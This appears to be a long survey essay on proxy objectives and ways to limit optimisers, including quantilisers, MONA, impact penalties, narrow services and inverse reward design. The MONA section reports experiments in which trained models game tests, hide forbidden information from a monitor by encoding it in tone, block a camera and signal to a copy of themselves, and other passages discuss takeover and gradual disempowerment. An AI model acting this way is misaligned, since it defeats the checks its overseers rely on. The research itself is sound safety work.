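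Nguyen's 2026 book, *The Score*, begins with how philosophy rankings captured his values. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, nobody told him to care about the rankings, but he nearly left the profession out of boredom before he gave them up and followed his curiosity. AI could reinforce this habit because developers train models on the data that institutions choose to collect. The University of Utah, where Nguyen teaches, gives the example of algorithms that optimise graduation rates but miss whether students have become more curious.

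Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, complains that Nguyen often conflates games with other things in his book, and notes that he admits having no great answer to how people can stop playing somebody else's game. Value capture is also hard to distinguish from an ordinary change of mind. Someone who took up running for her health and now mostly wants to run faster may have discovered something she enjoys. To tell the difference, Nguyen would look at whether she still asks herself if the new goal is good for her.

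### Russell's claim about social media

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has claimed that an optimiser can change people's values by itself. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible* that Clarke quotes, Russell writes of algorithms that choose posts to maximise clicks: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He thinks that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, and that the algorithms therefore learn to make users more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Clarke treats this as an example of opposition, because the people who would have to correct the system are the ones whose views it changes.

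Russell is right only if engagement ranking changes what people see, and this changes their beliefs in a way that makes them more predictable. The algorithm must also have learned to cause this change because it leads to more clicks. Researchers have tested the effects on content and beliefs much more directly than the effect on predictability or what the algorithm has learned.

The effect on content is well established, at least on Twitter (now X). *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 users in February 2023. It compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user with the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users rated all the tweets without knowing which list each came from. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by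 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. A selection based on which tweets users said they valued most was less angry and hostile, but may have been more likely to confirm their existing views.

Readers also felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their opponents after the algorithm's tweets. This was their immediate reaction to particular tweets, so it is weak evidence about lasting beliefs.

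Early experiments mostly found no detectable effect on beliefs. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. This changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

An experiment on X suggests why switching an algorithm off may be a poor test of what it has done. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three-quarters had been using the algorithm before and the rest had not, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching it on and off separately. The table shows the changes in percentage points, compared with similar users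 who kept their old feed:

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the changes in the first column are statistically significant. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and showed fewer posts from traditional media. People exposed to it began following conservative activists and kept following them after it was switched off, which helps to explain the difference between the columns. Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect which party people supported or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other. The University of St.Gallen, where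 Hodler works, suggests that party identities may take longer to change than opinions on current issues.

These results confirm that a feed algorithm can change opinions and that removing it may not reverse the change. They fit the rest of Russell's claim less well, because his mechanism should push people on the left further left and people on the right further right, but on X the average shift was towards conservative positions. Views of the Trump investigations did seem to change mostly among Trump's more loyal supporters, which is closer to what Russell predicted. Gauthier and colleagues did not measure whether users' clicks became easier to predict. Users who had avoided the algorithm before the experiment may also have been unusually easy or unusually hard for it to influence.

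The algorithm also probably didn't learn to change people. Milli and colleagues describe Twitter's ranking in April 2023 as a set of predictions about whether a user would engage with a particular tweet. A program that scores each tweet this way is not rewarded for making the user more predictable next month. The company could still unintentionally select an algorithm that changes people by testing several versions and keeping whichever brings users back most often.

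Extreme content can spread without any such plan. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which people's engagement changes the ranking, which changes what they look at next. In a controlled experiment, rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together made audiences more polarised and led them to read more ideologically extreme content, though people don't necessarily believe what they choose to read.

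### What it would cost to change the feed

As an explanation of why engagement ranking survives, the two companies' dilemma exaggerates what platforms would lose by switching to a better ranking. It assumes they would lose most of their users, but the largest test of alternatives found a much smaller loss. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change Americans' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. It assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion and demoted insults and outrage, while another added news from credible sources.

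Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That equals roughly two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth, but the effect on the researchers' overall index was only 0.03 standard deviations. The alternatives had no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. People spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X.

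Stray and colleagues expect that polarisation would fall further if platforms adopted such rankings themselves, partly because the extension could not change feeds in mobile apps and partly because people would then have a reason to write different posts. Small losses also matter to large companies. For a platform with a billion users, a daily loss of 0.37 minutes per user would total about 6 million hours a day.

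In simulations, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated that a chronological feed would reduce retweets by 1.5 per user on average but increase engagement in about a third of months. Together with the result for X, this suggests that platforms keep engagement ranking partly by choice, since competition alone does not seem to rule out the alternatives.

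### Dependency and lost skills

Clarke compares dependency on AI with dependency on electricity. If researchers found that electricity would eventually make the future worse, he expects people would modify the grid and try to discredit the research, but would be unlikely to give electricity up. With AI, people might also lose the ability to go back to doing the work themselves, for example if medical and law schools closed to save money because AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers.

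An invented example shows how early the deadline for changing course could come. A country whose surgeons are evenly spread over 30-year careers closes its surgical schools. Training a surgeon takes ten years, so the schools must reopen within twenty years if working surgeons are to see new students through to the end. At that point a third of the original surgeons are still operating, which may look like a comfortable reserve, even though the youngest will retire in ten years. Retired or foreign surgeons could still help after the deadline, so the loss becomes permanent only if the skill disappears almost everywhere.

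Workers' skill and influence need to be measured separately. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) reports Holm and Lorenz's finding that when AI gave workers orders, it reduced their autonomy at every skill level, which runs against the idea that automation always reduces the skills a job requires. An experienced nurse whose schedule comes from a program may know exactly how to improve it but have no authority to do so.

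Relying on AI is not necessarily harmful either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, distinguishes deference from disempowerment, in which people end up with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that aren't really their own. Someone may lose nothing important by letting a chatbot fill in a tax form, but a great deal by letting it decide whether they should leave their partner.

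The consultants who did worse with GPT-4 showed misplaced trust, but they had used it for only one task and had no time to lose skills. The most direct way to measure skill loss is to have people work without AI after months of using it and compare them with similar people who never had it. Even a clear loss would support only part of Clarke's mechanism, which also requires that nobody keeps teaching the skill.

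### Clarke's historical parallels

To find out whether his mechanisms could really lead to lock-in, Clarke looked at climate change, the agricultural revolution and the British colonisation of New Zealand.

Climate change is good evidence that incentives, lobbying and ambiguity can delay the repair of a flawed objective until some damage is irreversible. Electricity companies profited from fossil fuels and would have lost business if they had given them up alone. Five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the European Union between 2010 and 2020. Scientists did not reach a consensus on the cause of warming until the 1990s. As Clarke says, however, the damage is permanent because of the physics of the climate. The objective can still be replaced, since governments can tax or ban emissions. Climate scientists also have a great advantage over critics of a proxy, because power companies do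 not profit from keeping the measured temperature low.

Clarke argues that farming gave communities larger populations and more military power, so they displaced hunter-gatherers even though farmers may have been less healthy. After a few generations, they had too many people to feed by hunting and gathering, and had probably forgotten some of the skills. This is his best example of dependency, but researchers dispute some of the evidence that farmers were less healthy, and being unable to leave a way of life is different from being unable to influence a decision. Farming societies still needed people at nearly every stage of production, and people still ran them. Clarke's scenario removes that need, so the history of farming is weak evidence of what would happen then.

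The colonisation of New Zealand comes closest to a permanent loss of influence. In 1769 the Māori were its only inhabitants. Individual tribes gained from trading land for guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war, and by 1872 they had much of the influence over the country's future. Shah found the analogy surprisingly good. But the British had their own aims, and the Māori had neither built nor trained them, so they resemble the influence-seeking systems in Part II of Christiano's essay more than the flawed proxies in Part I.

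Clarke calls these parallels far from decisive, and he chose them because they show his mechanisms at work. He suggests that researchers also look for cases in which the same pressures did not lead to lock-in. The repaired health score is a small example of such a case.

### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a broader version of the danger, which they called gradual disempowerment. As Jedlička (2026) summarises their account in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI replaces people in work and economic decisions, produces more and more of the culture they consume, and takes over the running of the state. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the process becomes effectively irreversible.

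This argument is about why institutions serve people at all, whereas Christiano's is mainly about bad objectives. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI does the work, that reason weakens. Past corrections also depended on people having this kind of leverage. OpenAI, for example, needed to keep its users.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humanity as a whole is unlikely to lose control gradually if AI systems serve their users' interests. Some people would still own capital, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Political leaders and the heads of AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they are few enough to coordinate. The reply argues that a small group is more likely to end up with most of the power. It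 puts total disempowerment with well-aligned AI at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Defenders of the hypothesis answer that formal ownership can outlast real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, for example, but he has no say in how the government spends them.

The reply's main objection is weaker against Christiano's scenario, which assumes AI systems that pursue somewhat wrong objectives. The reply accepts that such systems might disempower people without seeking power, but doubts that they would stay only somewhat misaligned for long. It argues that systems aligned enough to help with alignment research would soon improve one another, and that if they were misaligned enough to sabotage it, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. This argument works only if someone can tell whether the research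 is succeeding. Alignment is hard to measure, so an AI system that optimised a proxy for it could report steady progress without any intent to deceive.

Jedlička objects that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance, such as strikes, protests and political conflict. They include feedback that makes the problem worse, but none that slows it down. The criticism is fair, though resistance can be slow and achieve little, as the Brooklyn residents who occupied their firehouse found.

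*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people could deal with the problem as it emerges, with help from powerful AI. Clarke is less sure that they would have time. Faster change is more likely to alarm people into acting but gives them less time, and he tentatively expects it to make matters worse because institutions move slowly even in an emergency.

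## Limiting how hard and where an optimiser works

Institutions may need years to replace a flawed objective, so some AI researchers want to limit the damage an optimiser can do in the meantime. One way is to limit its strength, so that it doesn't push the score as high as it could. Another is to limit its scope, so that it can change only a small part of the world. Dantzig could have limited strength by picking a menu at random from the hundred most filling suppers people actually cook. He could have limited scope by letting the computer choose only his portion sizes at the dinners Anne already made.

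### Settling for good enough

A satisficer accepts any option that scores above a set threshold. In the invented example, bread alone scored 360 and 7.5 kg of vinegar scored 7,500, so both pass a threshold of 300. Which one the program returns depends on its search order, which nobody chose with safety in mind.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that satisficers can behave in many different ways, so knowing that a system is a satisficer is little help in predicting what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. He thinks maximisers seem more dangerous partly because people better understand how they fail.

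A satisficer might also build a maximiser, as noted in *New paper* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. For example, an AI manager that has to earn at least a million dollars could hand the job to a trading program that earns as much as it can, since this is an effective way to meet almost any threshold.

Early stopping ends the search or the training before performance on the true goal starts to fall. It suits cases where optimising the proxy helps at first and does harm later, as in the over-optimisation curves that Gao and colleagues measured. To find the stopping point, developers need evidence of quality besides the proxy score. Early stopping doesn't help when the proxy is wrong from the start, as it was with the vinegar.

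### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to limit strength that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Her quantiliser needs an objective, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a trusted base distribution, which gives each option a probability. The base might be how likely a person would be to choose each option. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives an exact definition, which amounts to three steps:

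1. Rank the options by the objective, from best to worst.
2. Go down the list, adding up the base probabilities, until they total q. If the last option would take the total past q, count only as much of its probability as is needed.
3. Draw one of these options at random. Each option's chance is its counted probability divided by q.

Here is an invented example with q = 0.1, where the base distribution is what people cook:

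| Menu | Base probability | Score | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly vinegar | 0.001 | 7,500 | 0.01 |
| Mostly bran | 0.019 | 900 | 0.19 |
| Lentil stew and bread | 0.080 | 400 | 0.80 |
| Everything else | 0.900 | below 400 | 0 |

A maximiser would return vinegar every time, whereas the quantiliser returns it one time in a hundred and usually picks a filling supper that people eat. With q = 1 it would imitate the base, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

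The guarantee follows from the third step. Let D(a) be the base probability of option a, Q(a) the quantiliser's probability of choosing it, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. No option's chance can rise by more than a factor of 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all the options gives

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base. Suppose people following ordinary practice cause a disaster in one decision out of 100,000. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser's risk is at most 100 times as high, or 1 in 1,000. The bound holds even if nobody knows which options are disastrous or why the objective fails to penalise them. Taylor also proved that quantilisers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

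### What the guarantee leaves open

The bound is useful only against harms that are rare in the base distribution. If ordinary practice does harm in 2% of decisions, the bound at q = 0.01 is 200%, which rules out nothing. A quantiliser could therefore protect a hospital from a schedule that no manager would draw up, but not from neglect that is already common on its wards.

Small risks also add up. At 1 in 1,000 per decision, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent decisions is about 10%, compared with 0.1% for the base distribution. The problem is worse if a disaster takes several steps. Suppose it takes three, and people take each one only 1% of the time, so that they take all three once in a million attempts. A system that applies a quantiliser with q = 0.01 to each step separately could take all three every time. If it applied the quantiliser to whole plans instead, the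 chance of taking all three would be at most 1 in 10,000. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

The base may also be too weak. The factor of 1/q limits brilliant options as well as terrible ones. If a researcher has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a cure for some disease, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 that imitates researchers has at most a one-in-ten-million chance. In Yudkowsky's units, this quantiliser applies about 6.6 bits of optimisation pressure. Reducing q makes the quantiliser more capable, but loosens the bound on harm by the same factor.

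MIRI suggested that a quantiliser might avoid building a maximiser, because handing over the decision would be very unlikely under the base distribution. That was a reasonable hope in 2015, but people now routinely give tasks to AI agents, so delegation might be common in a base distribution drawn from present behaviour.

In *When to use quantilization*, Carey examined when the guarantee applies. He split the true goal into the objective and everything the objective misses, and assumed that the missing part is not too bad on average when people demonstrate the task. He argued that this is plausible because, although people may forget to list some failures in the objective, they should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

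Under this assumption, quantilisers have the best guarantee if the objective can overrate an option by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount. If it's the other way round, either pure optimisation or pure imitation has a better guarantee. If both kinds of error are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. This is a problem for a general-purpose agent, whose actions could turn out far better or far worse than their scores.

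Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad objectives. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line but scored points for being further to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to move forward but scored points for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers earned points but counted as cheating. He trained quantilisers on the better-scoring human demonstrations and compared them with one system that imitated all the demonstrations and another that maximised the score.

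The maximisers exploited the objective in all three tasks, and the quantilisers beat them on the true goal. But the quantilisers clearly beat plain imitation only with the robot, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the one task where the theory offered a guarantee. This mismatch with the theory may be partly due to approximation, because the quantilisers had to learn from a limited number of demonstrations. The experiments are good evidence that quantilising is better than maximising a bad objective, but weak evidence that it is better than imitation.

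### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

Developers of language models already use a related limit, the KL penalty for moving too far from a model's earlier behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, and a comparison with quantilisers helps to explain why.

A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from its base. Suppose again that the base causes a disaster once in 100,000 decisions. The quantiliser can cause one at most once in 1,000, because it limits the change in each action separately. But another policy at the same KL divergence could cause the disaster about 46% of the time and otherwise behave exactly like the base. KL divergence averages over everything a model does, so a huge change in one rare action can add as much to the divergence as a moderate change in all of them.

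Best-of-n sampling resembles a quantiliser. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so its probability of being chosen is at most n times its base probability. Choosing the best of 100 answers gives the same hundredfold bound as a quantiliser with q = 0.01. This limits the risk of rare disasters, but average quality can still fall as n grows.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to prevent this fall in language models by changing the score instead of limiting the search. The reward model is roughly accurate on typical answers and unreliable on unusual ones, so the method subtracts a penalty that grows with how unusual an answer is. Suppose a typical answer scores 0.80 and gets a penalty of 0.05, while an unusual one scores 0.95 and gets a penalty of 0.30. The typical answer then scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65.

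This pessimistic scoring works only if the answers the reward model overrates look unusual. Flattering answers may not look unusual, because they are common in ordinary conversation. The scoring would also penalise an excellent answer that no one has thought of before, because that answer would look unusual.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends combining several limits. According to the survey, weaker optimisation does not fix an unreliable reward, and a better-shaped reward still fails if optimisation is too aggressive.

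A limit on one part of a system may also leave other parts unrestricted. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to raise a language model's score: changing its weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising its instructions. It uses an exact example with a small set of outputs to show that where a scoring error occurs affects which behaviour each method favours. A developer could therefore keep a model close to its earlier behaviour in training, then lose the benefit by letting an agent rewrite its own instructions to score higher.

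### Pressure from outside

Armstrong argues that systems which don't maximise anything are especially vulnerable to other optimisation pressures, which might come from a process inside the system or from something like natural selection among many systems. A maximiser's strong aims counteract such pressure, but a satisficer lacks this defence, so even slight pressure might determine what it does.

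A hypothetical company runs 1,000 trading agents, each a quantiliser with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of adopting a very profitable but disastrous strategy. If each agent's chance is exactly 1 in 1,000 and the agents choose independently, the chance that at least one adopts the strategy is about 63%. The company then keeps the most profitable agent and copies it. This selection makes the company as a whole act as a maximiser, even though every agent stays within its limit.

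Armstrong's argument is conjecture. A maximiser's resistance to outside pressure can also be harmful, because if its objective is wrong, it may resist correction too. He concludes that the best candidate for safe AI is a maximiser whose objective extends well to new situations, but building one would require solving the problem of values that quantilisers were meant to avoid. Still, the example shows that a limit has to apply to the whole organisation, including the people who choose which systems to keep.

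### MONA and short planning horizons

Another approach limits how far ahead training encourages an optimiser to plan. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), addresses reward hacks that need several steps, such as tampering with a test before taking it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that maximise the immediate reward plus the expected sum of later rewards. MONA drops the later rewards and favours the action with the highest rᴵ + rᴬ, where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways the overseer already thinks are sensible.

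Suppose a coding agent writes a set of tests and then a program that has to pass them. The rewards below are invented:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Correct but too easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because they make the second step easier. Under MONA, the first step earns 0.9 whichever tests the agent chooses, so training favours neither easy tests nor thorough ones unless the overseer rewards thoroughness.

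Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. Another model graded the agent's tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The agent trained with MONA received less measured reward but wrote much better programs. This held across ten runs of each method.

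In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to lend. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with more doubt, and it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance stayed about the same after this change, and it scored roughly as well as possible without the forbidden information.

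The monitor made little difference. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid the information. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third experiment used a simple grid where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game after the first box went in. Agents with a long enough planning horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, but agents trained with MONA did not. The researchers also added errors to the overseer's estimates. When the errors were large, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but the researchers could still find a horizon that avoided the hack.

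MONA's benefit depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, approval came from the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems sensible, without waiting to see how well it works. This rules out much of the feedback that makes reinforcement learning effective.

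MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. The coding agent could still print the expected outputs, and a chatbot could still flatter its users. MONA also does not remove goals a model picked up elsewhere, and it may reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, but it turned out to be brilliant.

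The causal argument behind MONA is a theorem that the agent, while choosing an action, has no incentive from its training objective to influence later states or rewards. The experiments show that MONA can prevent reward hacking in practice, but the language-model tasks had only two steps, and the coding agent started with instructions to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. These experiments give little evidence of how much performance a company would lose by training a leading model this way.

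In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first. They warned that more advanced systems might learn to hide bad behaviour from monitors instead of avoiding it. Google's accidental penalty later produced a mild case of this.

### Penalties for side effects

An impact penalty lowers an agent's score for changing things it didn't need to change. Suppose a robot can mow a lawn in 30 minutes if it drives over a flower bed, or in 40 minutes if it goes round. If its objective is to minimise time, it flattens the flowers. If the penalty for flattening them is worth more than 10 minutes, it goes round.

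A penalty on all changes to plants covers flowers without the designer having to mention them. But mowing also changes plants, so the robot would avoid the penalty entirely by staying in the shed. The designer still has to say which changes are part of the task, how to compare a broken stem with a cut blade of grass, and what would have happened without the robot. Each choice requires the designer to specify some of the values that the penalty was meant to let them leave out.

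Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's ban on changing anything the objective omits is the strictest version. A rough penalty may be good enough for a robot in a garden. But almost every useful action by an agent that runs a company affects other people, so a penalty strong enough to prevent serious harm might also prevent most of the work.

### Narrow services

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed limiting each AI system's scope by dividing work among many services. He called this approach comprehensive AI services in his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. One service might translate documents and another design circuits, while others develop new services. Together they could do everything a general superintelligence could do, including improving AI, without a single agent pursuing its own plan.

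This would keep each optimiser closer to its intended domain, where people can check its results against a specific purpose. It would also let them replace one service without shutting down the rest. Drexler's claim that such a system could be fully general is a forecast, and so far companies have mostly sold general models instead, for work ranging from mathematical proofs to freelance projects.

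Some services are also hard to keep narrow. A service that plans a company's next ten years needs a broad model of the world and a way to search for plans that achieve a goal, so little would need to be added to make it an agent. If people connect a planning service to others that write code, send messages and spend money, the combination may act like an agent even though none of its parts does.

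### Strong optimisation in a small domain

The AI safety group Dovetail suggests that an optimiser can be extremely strong and still safe if it can act on only a restricted part of the world. A program that solves Dantzig's problem of assigning seventy people to seventy jobs fits this description. If one assignment is best, finding it among more than 10 to the power 100 possible assignments takes about 332 bits of optimisation pressure, compared with 6.6 for the quantiliser with q = 0.01. But the program can only return a list of who does which job.

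Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* compares optimisation with energy. The current in a power cable could do great damage elsewhere, but engineers understand electricity well enough to keep it in the wires. The group hopes systems theory will make it possible to contain optimisation as reliably, but presents this as a hypothesis. It also notes that some systems may stay within a domain only temporarily, because they are in a long-lasting state that eventually ends.

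An agent is harder to contain than an assignment program because it searches for whatever actions would achieve its goal. Dovetail's *Agents are dangerous* argues that only the agent's model of the world limits its domain. For example, an agent that knows how its own computer works may find a way to achieve its goal by manipulating the computer.

### Veedrac's paperclips

Veedrac argues in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* that removing the agent may not be enough. Veedrac imagines a very capable language model that only predicts text. It has no wants, no memory between answers and only a few seconds' worth of thought at a time. When a user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, the model suggests buying them online.

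The user asks for a better way, and this time the model writes a short program that prompts a language model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The model does this because it has learned to give good answers, and a program that tries many ideas at once is one, not because it has a goal of making paperclips or gaining power.

In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. If the user did, the program might crash or place a dozen unwanted orders, or it might produce further programs that share results, shut down less effective copies and search ever harder for paperclips. The danger would come from the quality of the answers, and the agent would only be a means of acting on them.

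Veedrac expects further restrictions to have the same problem. If the user forbids the model from calling itself, the model can suggest calling another model. If the model may only advise people on running a factory, excellent advice might lead them to build self-replicating machines that somebody could misuse.

One reader of *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* complained that it builds an elaborate story around an intuition, and thought that agency and optimisation power are clearly related under any reasonable definitions. The complaint is fair about the story's later steps, because the essay gives no evidence that loosely connected scripts would organise themselves so well, and each stage depends on the previous one succeeding. The first step has held up better, because people now often let AI agents run the code they write, so a user reading the program and deciding not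 to run it is no longer a typical safeguard.

Another reader replied that most highly optimised outputs are harmless. An extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood, for example, is only a number. Veedrac agreed about the example but said it was safe because the domain is narrow, and a number leaves little room for anything dangerous. A request for the shortest program that would produce the measurement has a much larger range of possible answers, some of which might do harm when run.

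Veedrac and Dovetail both think the danger depends on how much of the world an optimiser's output can affect, so a strong search over job assignments can be safe while one over arbitrary programs is not. They disagree about how many useful tasks fit into a small domain. Limiting the form of an output does not always limit its effects. For example, persuading Bob to vote for Alice takes only text, but the text affects what Bob does afterwards.

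Veedrac's argument also applies to quantilisers. A model that predicts text without maximising anything resembles a quantiliser with q = 1, with its own answers as the base distribution. If those answers can already be dangerous, a quantiliser's guarantee only limits the risk to a multiple of one that was too high.

### Whether limited systems can compete

Each of these limits gives up some performance, and people may abandon them if unlimited systems outcompete limited ones. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman are fairly optimistic about this. In *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, they compare a company that has a human chief executive and AI engineers with one that AI runs entirely. In the first company, only the chief executive needs a strategy for years ahead. The engineers have short-term goals, because people can judge a piece of software or a bridge design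 on its merits.

Barak and Edelman doubt that AI would be much better than people at long-term planning. Many systems, such as economies, are chaotic, so beyond a short horizon even a far more intelligent planner would do no better than simple rules. People with strong short-term AI could then keep up with AI that plans for the long term.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, disagrees. She argues that chaos removes the advantage of planning in systems that settle into a stable pattern, but wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time and show no sign of settling. A planner who sees further can therefore keep accumulating both. Another critic adds that a small lead may be enough to win, as when one army can forecast the weather a day further ahead than its enemy.

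Kosoy also questions whether short-term goals are easy to state. If people with short-term AI had to defend their computers against a long-term planner, they would need to tell their systems exactly what counts as a break-in. Barak replies that security researchers already catalogue and score vulnerabilities. Kosoy answers that a formal check depends on the accuracy of its model of the machine, so it could miss an attack through the hardware. She adds that most other fields are much harder to specify than software. She also thinks that training on short-term tasks could accidentally produce a system with long-term goals, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things.

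Nobody has tested which of these two companies would win, and the answer may vary by industry. A firm that blends gasoline probably gains little from an optimiser that plans a decade ahead, but an investment fund or an army might gain a great deal. A bad objective could also do the most damage in funds and armies. An investment fund that adopted MONA while its rivals trained on actual profits would face the same incentive as the two social media companies, which is one reason to consider legal limits as well as technical ones.

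## Making the objective uncertain or richer

Limiting an optimiser leaves its faulty objective in place. Some researchers would rather have the machine treat its written objective as evidence of what people want, and stay uncertain where that evidence gives no information. Others try to give a fuller description of what people want, or one that a machine can apply to cases nobody foresaw.

### Inverse reward design

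*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to travel across lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching its target quickly and staying off the grass. She never thinks of lava, so she includes no penalty for it. If the robot later comes to a lava field and follows its objective literally, it may drive in.

Alice's objective did work on the ground she had in mind. Inverse reward design asks which true goals would have made it a sensible objective to write for that ground. Let v be the weights Alice wrote for each type of terrain, w the weights that describe her true goal, and M the environment she was thinking of. The method assumes that

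P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β · w·φ(v)).

Here φ(v) lists what the robot would encounter on average in M if it followed v, such as the number of grass squares it would cross. The product w·φ(v) is the value of that behaviour by Alice's true standards. The number β stands for her skill as a designer. At β = 0 she writes objectives at random, and at a high β she nearly always writes one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true goal:

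P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ(v)) / Z(w).

P(w) is how plausible the goal was beforehand. Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over every objective Alice could have written. Without Z(w), a goal that assigns a high value to all behaviour would seem to explain any objective.

In an invented example, Alice's map has a dirt route of 12 steps and a shortcut of 8 steps, 4 of them on grass. Each step costs a point. Her true penalty for a step on grass is either 3 points or 0, with equal probability. She can write an objective that penalises grass, which sends the robot along the dirt, or one that ignores grass, which sends it over the shortcut. With β = 0.5:

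| True grass penalty | Value of dirt route | Value of shortcut | Chance that Alice writes a grass penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −12 | −20 | 98% |
| 0 | −12 | −8 | 12% |

Alice writes the penalty, so the robot raises its probability that she really dislikes grass from 50% to 89%. Suppose a square of lava could also be worth −100, 0 or +100 points to her, each with a probability of one third. No route on her map crosses lava, so her objective is equally sensible in all three cases, and the robot's probabilities for lava stay at one third each.

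The robot still has to decide what to do with this uncertainty. Suppose a new map has an 8-step route that crosses one square of lava and a 14-step route that stays on dirt. The average value of lava is zero, so a robot that maximises average value drives through it, scoring −8 instead of −14. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst goal that is still plausible. The lava route then scores −108, so the robot takes the dirt route.

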